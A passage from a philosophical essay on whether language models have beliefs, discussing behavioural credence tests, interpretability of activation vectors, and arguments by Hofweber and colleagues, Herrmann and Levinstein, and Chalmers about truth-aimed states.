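Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, other forms of agreement 0.1 and forms of disagreement 0.15. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.25, which goes to replies that avoid the question. The credence in p is therefore 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. If the model is consistent, the same calculation for the negation of p should give 0.2.

This test measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. It would misjudge a model that lies, and it can't distinguish playing a role from holding a belief. A fuller behavioural test does better because it also checks how the model responds when challenged. The models fine-tuned on historical personas asserted outdated claims but usually withdrew them under challenge, so they lacked many of the tendencies of a believer. Vogt mentions the harder problem that some beliefs have no obvious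 effect on behaviour.

Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside models because they thought models offered too little behaviour to interpret. A model can't collect on a bet, and in 2024 they could say that models did no long-term planning. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, so there is much more behaviour to interpret. But behaviour alone often fits several combinations of belief and desire, as with Ann and Ben at the two doors, and activations may help to decide between those combinations.

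On the behavioural view, a vector is not what makes something a belief, but it can still explain why a system has the tendencies it does. The view is therefore less of a threat to research on vectors than it first appears.

### Beliefs that ought to be true

Someone who wrongly believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it hasn't. Hofweber and colleagues argue that being subject to this standard of correctness is part of what makes a state a belief, and that a model trained only to predict text has no states that are subject to it. Its internal states are supposed to help predict the next word, so a false one that helps is not a mistake. Even if the model represented the world accurately, it would do so only because that made prediction easier.

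The same argument has been made about consistency. People should have consistent beliefs because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. But a language model learns from texts that constantly contradict each other, so a model that reproduced those contradictions would be doing what it was trained to do.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer a related objection by pointing out that a system can track truth without being trained for it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we form many true beliefs. So a text predictor may also represent what is true. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, but they ask whether a false representation of this kind would count as an error.

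The argument isn't meant to cover all language models. Training that rewards truthful answers could give a model's states the further function of being true, and so could a camera or a collection of texts chosen for accuracy. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, which isn't always what is true. But people also learn much of what they know from the approval and correction of others, so training on raters' judgments doesn't by itself rule out belief.

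Suppose two networks have exactly the same weights, but one got them from being trained to be truthful and the other happened to get them from learning to predict text. On this view, the first could have beliefs and the second could not, which is odd because they would give the same answers for the same internal reasons. No probe or steering experiment could tell them apart, so someone who wants to predict what a model will do can set the argument aside. Chalmers makes this easier by proposing "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has a goal of 70 degrees in this sense. But finding such attitudes in a model doesn't settle whether it believes anything in the full sense.

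The strongest defensible version of the vector view, then, is that a vector can carry a belief within a particular network. In a network with different weights, the same 4,096 numbers would probably mean something else or nothing. A belief also needs a link to what it is about, a structure that specifies who did what, and an influence on what the system does. By that standard, the vectors that represent debaters on Debate.org or pedestrians on a campus are not beliefs, because the debaters and pedestrians don't use them. An activation in a language model is at least a candidate, because the model computes with it.
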